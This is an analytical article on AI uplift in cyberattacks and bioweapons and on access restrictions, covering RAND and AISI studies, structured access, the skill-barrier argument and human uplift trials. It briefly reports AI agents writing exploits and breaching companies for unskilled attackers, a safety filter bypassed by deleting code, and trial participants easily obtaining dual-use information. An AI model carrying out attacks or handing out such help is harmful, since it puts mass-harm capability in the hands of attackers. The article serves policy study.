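# Restricting access to AI capabilities that lower the skill needed for dangerous actions

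## What it means for AI to lower the skill barrier

The skill barrier to an action is the knowledge, practice and judgement a person needs to carry it out. Some of the most harmful actions, such as breaking into a power grid's computers or making a pathogen, have long required years of training. AI can now supply part of that skill to people who lack it. Developers and governments have responded with access restrictions, which are rules or mechanisms that let some people use a capability and keep others from it. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American AI developers, began reserving some of their models' hacking abilities for people and organisations they had checked first. Whether such restrictions justify the burden they place on legitimate users depends a good deal on which skills the AI supplies and which the person still needs.

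### The same agent in two pairs of hands

Two people might use the same AI agent, an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks for a user instead of only answering questions. One is a penetration tester, a professional who simulates cyberattacks on a client's systems to learn how a real attacker could get in. The other has never worked in computer security.

With AI agents, people without security training can now do some of the work of hacking. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) at RAND, an American research institute, gave Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, a set of "capture the flag" challenges, in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable machine. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and a person stepped in only when a process hung. Using models available to anyone in April 2026,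 the agent solved every challenge in under an hour each, for less than $20 in total. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result with a stronger model that Anthropic released only to selected partners. Anthropic engineers without formal security training asked the model in the evening to find a way to run code on someone else's machine, and by the next morning it had produced a complete, working exploit.

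Criminals have also used AI agents to break into companies. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) describes a man who typed vague orders such as "recon this" and left the agent to find exposed services, write the attack code and collect the data. Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026) reports that one hacker with AI agents broke into the websites of more than 100 companies for only a few thousand dollars.

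The tester keeps an advantage, much of it in judgement. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found that a model asked to look for bugs will report some whether or not the code has any, and that speculative findings vastly outnumber solid ones, though Mythos Preview did better on this. A newcomer who can't sort such a list as a tester can has to trust it or let the agent try everything. Expertise also matters when the target is unusual. According to Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, the model will probably be weakest on software unlike its training data, such as the industrial control systems that run power grids. An attacker who already knew that field could still use the model to multiply their efforts. In a hacking contest of 1,078 teams, experienced teams made sizeable gains with AI agents while less-skilled teams had weaker results, IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic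 AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* reported in March 2026.

Newcomers are also bad at hiding. The man who breached 14 companies asked the agent to edit his CV, which had his full name on it, and later confirmed his home internet address to it. The researchers who recovered his sessions found no evidence that he made any money. Agents working without human direction are also bad at hiding. In November 2026, Google described an attack by Russian-speaking hackers as the first fully automated AI cyberattack. Otto (2026) notes in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that the tools were fast but left conspicuous traces.

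It is less certain how a newcomer would fare against a defended target. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested Mythos Preview on practice networks that had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so it could not be sure that the model would succeed against well-defended systems. In May 2026 AISI reported that a later version had completed both of its practice networks, which were still undefended. The gap between newcomer and tester has therefore narrowed most clearly on exposed and badly maintained machines, which are common. SC Media reports that Amazon's cloud company, AWS, traced break-ins at more than 600 firewall devices in 55 countries to an attacker of low to medium skill, probably working alone, who needed no previously unknown flaw.

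### Terms

A newcomer who uses AI can gain an ability without the skill that used to come with it. *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026), published on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, *Schneier on Security*, traces this separation to well before AI. "Script kiddies" broke into computers with tools that other people had written and that they did not understand. However, they depended on a skilled person having prepared the right tool, whereas an AI agent can write one on demand.

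Special controls are needed for *consequential actions*, which can seriously harm many people or systems and are hard to undo, but not for every harmful use of such an ability. Examples include shutting down a hospital network or releasing a pathogen, but not defacing a website. Cyberattacks have begun to approach that level. Switzerland confirmed five attacks that used AI agents, of which four succeeded, two of them against operators of critical infrastructure (The Hacker News, *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators*, 2026). The use of an agent doesn't by itself prove that AI lowered the skill barrier, since experts also use agents, mostly to work faster.

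*Uplift* is how much more a person achieves with an AI system than with the other means open to them, such as a search engine. A chatbot that recites a textbook correctly gives no uplift to somebody who owns the textbook. The term is also used without this comparison. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026), for example, defines capability uplift as the ability of AI systems to perform complex research tasks faster and with less need for human expertise. A figure for uplift therefore means little unless the reader knows what the comparison group had.

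A *dual-use capability* can be used for both legitimate work and serious harm, often through the same steps. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of the request "Find vulnerabilities in my code," which may come from a programmer repairing a product or from a thief who has someone else's code.

Because the request looks the same in both cases, attention shifts to the person who makes it. A *vetted user* is a person or organisation that somebody has checked before granting access. An *accountable user* is one whom others can identify and hold responsible for how they use that access. Users are often both, but not always. A customer who signs up under their real name, and whose activity the supplier logs, is accountable even if nobody looked into their background. A vetted laboratory whose supplier keeps no record of its requests is hard to hold to account,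 and OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) warns that its more permissive models may come with limits on such unrecorded use. Neither vetting nor accountability works when access is stolen. The man who breached 14 companies ran a copy of Claude that he had taken from a software developer, so the account did not reliably show who was using it.

### Four kinds of help

AI can lower the skill barrier by supplying information, giving step-by-step guidance, troubleshooting, or carrying out the task itself. In laboratory work, for example, each kind of help leaves the person with something different to do.

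Information is the simplest kind of help AI can give. In the tests behind AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models have answered open-ended biology questions better than people with doctorates since 2024. Beginners also need guidance, because facts alone do not tell them what to do first. The same report describes models that write a laboratory protocol, the full instructions for an experiment, within seconds and at the reader's own level, where a human expert would need several hours. Laboratory work usually goes wrong at some point, and models can then help with troubleshooting, which a beginner would otherwise get from an experienced colleague. A user can now photograph a contaminated dish and ask what happened. In mid-2025, models first outperformed experts on AISI's troubleshooting questions of this type.

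With all of this help, the user still has to act, and a person who misreads a step or has clumsy hands can fail even with perfect advice. When an AI agent carries out part of the task, the user no longer has to do that part.

In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, a RAND study run between September 2025 and January 2026, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) gave hacking challenges to 157 people, half of whom could use AI models. The AI helped novices most with the opening questions. The researchers call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that people picked up some basics and the motivation to carry on, as opposed to "execution" uplift across the whole attack. Nearly everybody failed the harder challenges, with or without AI. In a later RAND study by Sperisen and colleagues, Claude Code solved those challenges with hardly any human involvement.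 The later study used newer models as well as a different way of using them, and nobody has separated the two effects, so the results aren't directly comparable. But most participants with AI access in the earlier trial got stuck on carrying out the attack, even with up to eight hours and a capable chatbot.

The Hacker News (2026) argued in June that unskilled attackers using an agent are now limited by the model they choose and no longer by their own expertise. If that is right, a given attack requires only the skill to install the agent, describe the goal and pay the bill. Who can carry out the attack then depends less on training and much more on who may use which model.

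The argument is weaker outside computing. An agent can break into a server because the whole job takes place on computers, but growing a virus requires a person with equipment, materials and practical skill. Chan and colleagues conclude that uplift so far affects mainly digital tasks, and that tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and find hard to write down, remains a substantial barrier in the laboratory. Automation is weakening this distinction in some cases. They cite an experiment in which a model's scripts directed a liquid-handling robot to assemble DNA correctly. They ask evaluators to measure information, planning, troubleshooting and physical execution separately, because a high score on one is little evidence of ability in the others.

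### Forms of restriction

Developers and governments can intervene at several points:

- withholding a model altogether, or from everyone but a few partners;
- refusing requests, either by training the model to decline or with a safeguard classifier, a program that reads requests and answers and blocks those it judges dangerous;
- unlocking functions for verified users that other customers do not get;
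- keeping a model's weights private (the weights are its trained parameters, and whoever has a copy can run the model without the developer);
- controlling physical inputs, such as synthetic DNA or the precursors of chemical weapons;
- punishing misuse afterwards, for instance with the prison sentences of up to ten years that US law allows for breaking into computer networks.

Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, arrange these measures along a "Misuse Chain", in which an actor acquires capabilities, misuses them and causes harm, and society then responds. All the measures except punishment act on capabilities. Anderljung and Hazell regard intervening at that stage as blunt, because nobody yet knows what the user will do with the output, and legitimate users are restricted too. They accept it where the potential harm is high, later measures would not suffice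 and the intervention can be targeted. A pathogen release fits these conditions fairly well, since arresting the person responsible would not stop the pathogen from spreading.

The measures also depend on one another. Refusals and user checks do little once the weights are public. Anderljung and Hazell point out that a user could switch off the safety filter in early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion by deleting a few lines of code.

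### Structured access

The idea that people can use a model without possessing it predates the current programmes. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) responded to a debate among AI researchers about publication norms, which concern what code and models to publish and what to hold back. Toby Shevlane, then at the University of Oxford, thought this framing too narrow. A trained model is a file that people can copy, but it is also a tool, and a developer can let people use it in certain ways without giving them the file.

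He argues that withholding selected information works badly for know-how, because users end up knowing either too little to do anything or enough to do everything, including harm. His example is DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft researchers released without the code needed to produce text because they worried about offensive output. People could either not use it at all or find substitute code online and use all of it. Information also spreads once it is released, and its author cannot take it back.

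Structured access combines two sets of controls. *Use controls* determine who may use the system, for what and how much. Some are built into the software, and others are part of the procedure for getting access. For example, a developer that does not want its model to diagnose patients can turn away customers who plan to use it that way, without having to remove medical text from the training data. *Modification and reproduction controls* stop users from retraining or copying the model to escape those rules. Both sets are easier to enforce when the model runs on the developer's servers. Shevlane's main example was OpenAI's GPT-3, an early language model. Customers needed approval, and OpenAI sorted uses into generally safe ones such as extracting keywords, forbidden ones such as spam, and others that it judged case by case. OpenAI could also monitor customers' use and cut off their access.

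Shevlane already mentioned tiered access for different types of user. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (April 2026) described OpenAI as shifting its focus from what models can do to who gets the most sensitive capabilities. Agents make this approach more attractive than it was for GPT-3. Closing an account can't take back advice the user has already received, but it does take away the ability of a user who relies on an agent to carry out the work, unless a comparable model is free to download. Shevlane also anticipated the complaint that structured access concentrates power in the developers, and answered that governments or independent bodies could set the rules.

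### Timeline, 2022 to December 2026

- January 2022: Shevlane describes structured access.
- March 2023: Anderljung and Hazell set out when restricting capabilities is warranted.
- 2023: A US executive order calls for evaluations of whether AI lowers barriers to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, as Chan and colleagues recount.
- 2025: A model completes expert-level hacking tasks for the first time in AISI's tests.
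- February 2026: OpenAI pilots verified access for cybersecurity.
- April 2026: Anthropic gives Claude Mythos Preview to roughly 50 partners.
- June 2026: Anthropic adds about 150 organisations, as announced in Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).
- October 2026: Claims Journal reports one hacker's break-ins at more than 100 companies' websites.
- November 2026: Google reports a fully automated AI cyberattack; Switzerland confirms successful attacks on critical infrastructure.

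## Skill as a safeguard against misuse

Nobody designed the skill barrier as a safety measure, but it has worked as one. Most people who might want to release a pathogen don't know how, and most people who know how don't want to. Much of the case for access restrictions rests on the worry that AI will remove this protection. The argument has five steps:

1. Few people want to cause mass harm.
2. Few people have the skill to cause it.
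3. People with the skill are less likely than others to want the harm, because training takes years, instils norms, gives them something to lose and makes them known to colleagues.
4. AI supplies the skill without the training.
5. Something else must therefore do the screening that training used to do.

The need for skill offers some protection even if skilled people are no less willing than anyone else to cause harm. If few people are willing, few are skilled, and the two traits are independent, very few people have both. Making the skill more common increases that number in proportion. If training also tends to keep the skill from those most likely to misuse it, AI that makes the training unnecessary removes that protection too.

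### From rare materials to common skill

Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, raised an early version of this worry in *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000). He observed that nuclear weapons had required rare materials and protected information, and that chemical and biological weapons programmes had tended to need large facilities. He expected genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics to need neither rare materials nor large facilities, so that knowledge alone would be enough to misuse them. He called this "knowledge-enabled mass destruction", and thought self-replication made it worse because an engineered organism, unlike a bomb, can multiply.

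Joy's example of an extreme individual was Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs killed three people over 17 years and seriously injured a friend of Joy's. Joy remarked that the world was lucky Kaczynski was a mathematician and not a molecular biologist. The example only partly fits the argument, because Kaczynski was highly educated and patient and still wanted to kill. The subject he had studied limited him.

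The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument a more general form in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Keeping the method secret would not have worked for long, because other physicists would have found it independently. Governments could have tried to confiscate glass and batteries, but probably only after several cities had been destroyed. Bostrom concludes that humanity was lucky that nuclear weapons turned out to be hard to make.

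Nick Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would act to destroy civilisation even if they would suffer greatly for it. Any randomly chosen person has a small chance of wanting to destroy a city, whether out of hatred, delusion or curiosity, or for extortion, so a large enough population will include some people who want to. Catastrophe becomes likely once enough of them also have the means.

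A skill barrier that protects adequately against one weapon can be far too low for a more destructive one. Bostrom compares two projects that would each take five semi-skilled people a year. If the project produces one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. If it produces a biological agent that can kill billions from a single release, one successful group would be enough to destroy civilisation, and he thinks this would probably happen within a few years.

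Bostrom leaves open whether any such technology remains to be discovered. The economist Robin Hanson (2018) is more doubtful. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, he questions whether technology is moving the world towards "easy nukes" and warns about relying too heavily on governance to prevent them.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, applied the argument to AI in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He suggests that people with more ability to do harm may tend to have less motive. Someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate, a promising career, a stable personality and a lot to lose. A "disturbed loner" can carry out a school shooting but probably can't make a pathogen. Amodei fears that AI will make the loner as capable as a virologist without giving him the virologist's reasons to hold back. He is mainly concerned about AI guiding someone interactively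 over weeks or months, as technical support staff talk a customer through a repair, rather than revealing a single dangerous fact.

Amodei thinks the best objection is that people who could use AI this way may not choose to. A biological attack might infect the attacker, is hard to aim at particular victims, and doesn't suit the military-style fantasies of many violent people. It could also take more patience than most of them have. He would bet against an attack happening immediately after the ability to carry one out becomes widespread. Even so, he calls the lack of motive "very flimsy protection", because motives change, ideological terrorists can be patient, and only one attack has to succeed, even if the motive is rare.

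### Aum Shinrikyo and the anthrax letters

Two cases test the claim that the need for training keeps dangerous skills from people who would misuse them. Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese cult that had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995, when it released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway and killed 14 people. It had earlier attempted attacks with botulinum toxin and anthrax. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) reconstructs these efforts with the help of key insiders. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of that research, reports in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that the head of the biological programme had studied veterinary medicine and gone on to doctoral studies in virology. Another senior member was a medical doctor.

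Their training doesn't seem to have restrained them. According to Bleek, moral inhibitions appear to have played little role in the move from killing individuals to attempting mass murder. The cult began by secretly disposing of the body of a follower who had drowned by accident, then killed a member who wanted to leave, and later killed a lawyer and his family. Each crime made the next one easier and made it harder for anyone involved to leave. Training is also supposed to protect the public by surrounding scientists with colleagues who can notice when one of them is planning something terrible, but in Aum the colleagues were accomplices.

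The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States and made 17 others ill. The Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) concludes that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, posted them alone. Ivins had a doctorate, had published more than 50 papers on anthrax and had worked at the laboratory for 27 years when he died. He killed himself in 2008 as prosecutors were preparing to seek an indictment, so no court tried the case. The National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011) reports that a committee of scientists found the scientific evidence could not by itself settle where the spores came from. The attribution to Ivins therefore also depends on circumstantial evidence, such as his late hours in the laboratory just before each mailing.

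If the attribution is right, Ivins's long career did not deter him and may have given him a motive. The Department of Justice argues that his life's work appeared headed for failure unless something unexpected happened, and that he faced growing public criticism for it. Fear of losing a career may keep someone from misusing their skills, but it may also drive them to do something desperate when the career is about to fail.

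His case also shows how vetting can fail. A court-ordered panel found that his psychiatric history would have disqualified him from the security clearance he needed to work with anthrax. CBS News' *Panel* reports that he had named his former psychiatrist on a disclosure form, but background investigators never interviewed her or read her records. The panel also concluded that only his involuntary commitment for psychiatric treatment had prevented a mass shooting, Lawfare reports. If so, he was also willing to commit violence that takes far less skill than an anthrax attack.

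Neither case disproves a negative correlation, which is a claim about averages. Testing it would require comparing the share of trained biologists who want to kill many people with the share among everyone else, and two attacks don't provide those figures. Amodei makes a related point about the finding that many terrorists are relatively well educated. If an attack requires a lot of skill, the people who succeed will be skilled, even if very few skilled people want to kill.

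But by the same reasoning, the record of attacks can't confirm the negative correlation between skill and the will to do harm either. Amodei points to school shootings as evidence that less able people commit violence when it requires little ability. Such crimes would be more common than biological attacks even if will and skill were unrelated, because far more people are able to commit them. It is reasonable to guess that trained people are safer than others, given how few of the world's many biologists have attacked anyone with a pathogen, but how much safer is unknown.

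The anthrax investigation gives firmer support to another benefit of scarce skill, which is that it helps police narrow down suspects after an attack. Investigators drew up their lists of suspects partly from scientific ability and access to the right strain. Once genetic tests traced the spores to a single batch, only a small number of people remained. Even then, the investigation took seven years and more than 600,000 hours of work, and investigators focused for a time on another scientist whom the FBI later ruled out. If AI had made the necessary skill common, scientific ability would have been much less useful for identifying suspects, although access to the strain would still have narrowed the search.

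### Power without discipline

People sometimes combine the screening argument with the claim that those who gain power without discipline use it less responsibly. In Michael Crichton's novel *Jurassic Park* (1990), the mathematician Ian Malcolm compares scientific power with the martial arts. He thinks a student who spends years learning to kill with bare hands also learns when not to. In his view, scientists who build on other people's discoveries gain power more like an heir gains money, without the effort that would have taught them to respect it.

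Crichton's character claims that long training itself changes people, which is a stronger claim than the one about screening. Training could protect the public merely by putting off impulsive people, without changing anyone who completes it. His claim also covers carelessness, so it would apply to well-meaning users who do damage because they don't understand the tool.

There is little evidence that training makes people less likely to misuse a dangerous ability. A proper test would compare similar people who had gained the same ability with and without the training, and Joy, Bostrom and Amodei don't offer one. The man who breached 14 companies with stolen access to Claude was careless, but he had already chosen to commit a crime, and his lack of training may explain only why he did it clumsily. Aum's scientists had years of training and misused what they had learned, as did Ivins if the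 government is right. These few cases don't rule out that training reduces misuse on average.

Amodei also mentions discipline, but he mostly means the perseverance to finish a long, difficult project. The need for this kind of discipline protects the public in a more obvious way, because a person who gives up after two failed experiments won't produce a weapon, whatever their intentions. An AI model that explains each failure may reduce the perseverance they need, and an agent that does the work unattended may reduce it much further.

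The two claims also lead to different policies. If the only problem is that AI gives skill to people with bad intentions, a supplier could give access to anyone whose identity and purpose it had checked. If power without training makes ordinary people reckless, the supplier would also have to ask for evidence of training. That rule would exclude many harmless users because of a claim that nobody has properly tested.

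### Knowledge that people cannot write down

The main objection to the claim that AI can supply the skill concerns tacit knowledge, the know-how that comes with practice. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a political scientist who studies weapons programmes, developed this objection from cases including the former American and Soviet biological weapons programmes. In *Barriers to bioweapons* (2012), she argues that a programme can gather the relevant information and expertise and still fail, because success also depends on intangible factors. In her book *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2015), she describes developing these weapons as slow and expensive, with results that rarely match expectations however much a programme spends.

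An article in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs extends the objection to AI. A written protocol contains only what its author could express, so even a very detailed one leaves out part of what the author knows. The same is true of a recipe written by an AI model. *Book review*, an essay on Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book, describes a small example from ordinary laboratory work, the difficulty of learning to freeze cells from old papers. A batch can die because someone tapped the container until the contents were cloudy, but not cloudy enough.

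Aum's failures fit this account well. The cult spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons and, by one estimate, produced 450 metric tons of liquid that it hoped contained botulinum toxin. Nobody appears to have fallen ill from it, not even a cult member who reportedly almost drowned in a tank of it. Bleek thinks the cult most likely never obtained suitable bacteria, and would probably have failed at later stages even if it had. The head of the programme had trained in virology, which did not provide the tacit knowledge needed to work with bacteria.

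Aum Shinrikyo's chemists did better than its biologists. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary who led a study of the cult, said at the study's launch that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", but that a trained person can make a chemical weapon by following a recipe. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) covers the launch. If he is right, written instructions from an AI model would lower the barrier more for chemical weapons than for biological ones, at least for people who already have some training.

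Other researchers think the importance of tacit knowledge has been exaggerated. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, warn that safety assessments which rely on it may create a false sense of security. One of their cases is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. This shows that a determined person can acquire difficult practical skills, but it doesn't contradict Danzig because the skills were chemical. They also discuss past efforts to document the steps for producing contagious viruses, which bear more directly on biology. Writing down more of that work would leave less of it dependent on tacit knowledge.

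Bungling also makes it harder to draw a lesson from Aum. *Aum Shinrikyo's Nuclear and Chemical Weapons Development Efforts* attributes many of the cult's engineering failures to fantastical thinking, ideological constraints and capricious leadership. A chatbot might point out to such a group that a plan is unworkable or that a test has failed, though it can't give the group a sensible leader. Bleek warns that later groups may be less inept than Aum.

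Tacit knowledge is therefore a good reason to doubt that instructions alone can turn a beginner into a virologist. It is a weaker reason to doubt that a model could do so by giving troubleshooting advice during the work. Only trials with people who have never worked in a laboratory can show how much such advice helps them.

### Counting capable attackers

A simple calculation shows how the parts of the argument fit together. The figures are purely illustrative, because nobody knows the real ones.

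Suppose that 1 in 10 million people would be willing to carry out a mass-casualty attack, or 800 people in a world of 8 billion. Suppose also that 1 in 100,000 people are able to do it, and that willingness and skill are unrelated. The expected number of people who are both willing and able is 800 ÷ 100,000, or 0.008, so there is less than a 1% chance that even one exists. If AI makes 1 in 100 people able, the expected number rises to 8. A restriction that stops 90% of them lowers it to 0.8.

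An expected number of 0.8 still leaves about a 55% chance of at least one capable attacker. To get back to 0.008, the restriction would have to stop 99.9% of capable attackers. Whether stopping 90% is good enough depends on the harm. If each attacker could shut down one hospital network, the restriction would prevent nine-tenths of the expected damage. If one attacker could start a pandemic, the restriction would still help a great deal, but the world would remain in serious danger.

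The calculation changes if will and skill are correlated. The expected number of capable attackers is then

*population × share willing × share able × r*,

where *r* is how many times as likely a willing person is to have the skill as an average person. If the two traits are unrelated, *r* is 1. Amodei's suggestion amounts to an *r* below 1. The table uses 0.1 and 10 as examples.

| Link between will and skill | Before AI | With AI | With AI and a restriction that stops 90% |
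|---|---|---|---|
| No link (*r* = 1) | 0.008 | 8 | 0.8 |
| Willing people are a tenth as likely to be able, until AI removes the link | 0.0008 | 8 | 0.8 |
| Willing people are a tenth as likely to be able, even with AI | 0.0008 | 0.8 | 0.08 |
| Willing people are ten times as likely to be able, before and after AI | 0.08 | 80 | 8 |

If Amodei is right that AI will break a negative correlation between skill and willingness to cause harm, the number of capable attackers grows 10,000-fold instead of 1,000-fold, but it ends at 8 either way. Whether trained people are less likely than others to want to cause harm therefore affects how much protection the world is losing, but not how many capable attackers there will be once the correlation is gone. That number depends on whether people who want to cause harm can use AI as well as everyone else can. If most of them lack the patience for months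 of laboratory work, some of the old protection survives.

The correlation between skill and intent to cause harm could also be positive, because people who want to cause harm may seek out the skills to do it. This is easier for a group than for a loner, since only some of its members need the skills. Aum Shinrikyo's leader, a former yoga teacher and acupuncturist, did not need scientific training because the group already had scientists among its followers.

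A check that turns away 90% of unsuitable applicants may also stop far fewer of the determined ones, who are prepared to lie or steal an account. If it stopped only half of the willing attackers, 4 of the original 8 would remain.

The number of people willing to carry out an attack can also change. Amodei notes that mass murderers tend to copy one another. Serial killing was common in the 1970s and 1980s, and mass shootings became more common later, with no technological change to explain the shift. Bostrom likewise expects more people to consider a form of attack once somebody has carried it out. A first successful attack could therefore make more people willing to attempt one just when many of them had become able to.

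### Other ways to screen

If AI does spread the skill, restricting access to AI is only one possible response. Joy proposed giving up whole areas of technology, which Amodei rejects as too pessimistic. Bostrom thinks general protection against technologies like "easy nukes" would require real-time surveillance of the entire world. For biology, he also lists narrower measures, such as background checks on laboratory staff and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA for everyone else. Amodei wants AI companies to block dangerous answers, but he also supports transparency laws, checks on DNA orders and better defences against disease.

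How much screening a field needs depends partly on how well people can defend against attacks. Amodei expects little from defence in biology, because a pathogen spreads by itself while people have to organise detection and vaccination. He is more hopeful about computer security, where he thinks defenders could keep up if they invest enough. AI has lowered the skill barrier most clearly in computing, where defence is more promising and attacks are much less likely to kill people. The screening argument is strongest in biology, but practical skill still offers more protection there.

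The need for training was always a crude screen against misuse. It kept out nearly everyone, including millions of people who would have done no harm, but it didn't keep out Aum Shinrikyo's scientists. An access restriction can admit more legitimate users, but only if someone can tell them apart from attackers. Such vetting can fail, as it did when the investigators who vetted Bruce Ivins missed a warning he had given them himself.

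It may be easier to notice who is seeking dangerous skills than to judge their intentions. A beginner who wanted to learn laboratory work once had to approach specialists, some of whom might have become suspicious. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, points out that such a person can now ask a chatbot instead, although doing laboratory work and buying equipment still leave traces that the authorities know how to look for. The chatbot conversation can also leave a trace if the model runs on a supplier's servers and the supplier keeps records, but a model running on the user's own computer leaves no such record with anyone else.

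## How much AI helps people who lack the skill

Tests of how much AI helps people do dangerous things range from exams that a model takes alone to eight weeks of laboratory work by beginners. The results seem at first to contradict each other. By early 2025, an AI model could outscore nearly all the virologists who took the same exam. That summer, beginners with access to the model completed a virus-making exercise no more often than beginners who had only the internet.

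The studies also differ in whose ability they measure. AI can raise the *floor*, which is what an untrained person can do, or the *ceiling*, which is what an expert can do. Raising the floor increases the number of people who could carry out an attack, while raising the ceiling helps the few who are already capable of one to work faster or do more damage. Credential checks would stop more untrained attackers than experts, because the experts have the credentials. Several of the trials run in 2026 recruited biologists with doctorates, so they give only indirect evidence about beginners.

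### Exams for models

The Virology Capabilities Test (2025) covers how to fix virology experiments that have gone wrong. OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of virology experts on questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. Newer models have moved further ahead. Claude Mythos Preview scored 57%, against an average of 22% for experts, according to its system card, Anthropic's document on the model's abilities and risks.

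These scores measure what a model knows and whether it can apply that knowledge to a question an expert has already put into words. They can't measure uplift, because no beginner takes part. They also depend heavily on the questions, so a single exam could give the wrong impression of whether AI is better than an expert at troubleshooting experiments. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports results from two troubleshooting exams. All the models tested, including o3, scored above the human average of 40% on 350 virology questions from SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that also supplies the Virology Capabilities Test. On 108 questions about mistakes planted in common laboratory protocols, the same models all scored below the median of 42% for 19 scientists with doctorates.

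DualChem is a newer chemistry exam that the data company Scale AI developed with the US government's AI testing centre. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that it has 600 questions that could serve either legitimate or harmful work. About 30 leading models generally got half of them right, and the best got about 67%. The models usually answered even when they recognised that a question was dual-use. Scale's research lead said the company wanted to know how much the models could help a novice, but the exam tests only the models' answers, not what a novice would manage to do with them.

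### Plans on paper

RAND and OpenAI ran early trials with human participants and published them in 2024. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) classifies both as studies of written planning and information retrieval, which involve no laboratory work.

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic ran a trial in which participants had up to two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a bioweapon. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes groups of 8 to 10 people, one with basic internet resources and another that could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The group with Claude did notably better, and the result helped persuade Anthropic to put Opus 4 under its stricter "AI Safety Level 3" protections. Anthropic called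 this a precaution, because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic science training to develop such weapons. In groups that small, one or two unusually able people can shift the average, and a plan can score well even if it would not work.

A larger study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), found a bigger effect. It gave 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments eight sets of computer-based tasks, a mix of multiple-choice questions and design problems that took up to 13 hours. Participants with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also beat experts without it on three of the four sets that experts had answered.

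That comparison makes the novices look somewhat better than it should, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. Only ten of the 57 participants, from subjects such as English and philosophy, did the written and multiple-choice tasks. They alternated between working with AI and without it, which keeps differences in ability from distorting the result, but ten people still may not be typical of beginners in general. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, and most of them did a single task. Some participants had tested language models before.

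The models often scored higher on their own than the novices using them did, so the novices were failing to get the models' best answers or were overruling good ones. The safeguards at the time did little to stop participants from getting information relevant to dual-use work, and nearly 90% reported little difficulty in getting it.

### At the laboratory bench

Hong and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation Active Site, ran the largest trial so far of how much AI helps beginners in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks' hands-on experience of the relevant techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

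Between June and August 2025, the participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory and a description of each goal, but no protocol, teacher or list of the right materials. They could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

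Three of the tasks made up the core of the process. Four people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five people without it (6.6%). Nine successes are too few to tell whether AI made a difference. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate by three-quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half. The researchers had planned for success rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

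The partial results slightly favour AI. In the cell culture task, which involved keeping human cells alive and growing, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. This difference fell just short of statistical significance, but it was significant among people who attended nearly every session. The AI group also finished the task about six days sooner. The researchers split the tasks after the first into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate than the internet group on 21 of them.

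Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than a planned one, but it gives the most informative figure available for beginners doing lab work. The estimate suggests that mid-2025 models helped modestly and that a fourfold improvement like the one on written tasks is unlikely.

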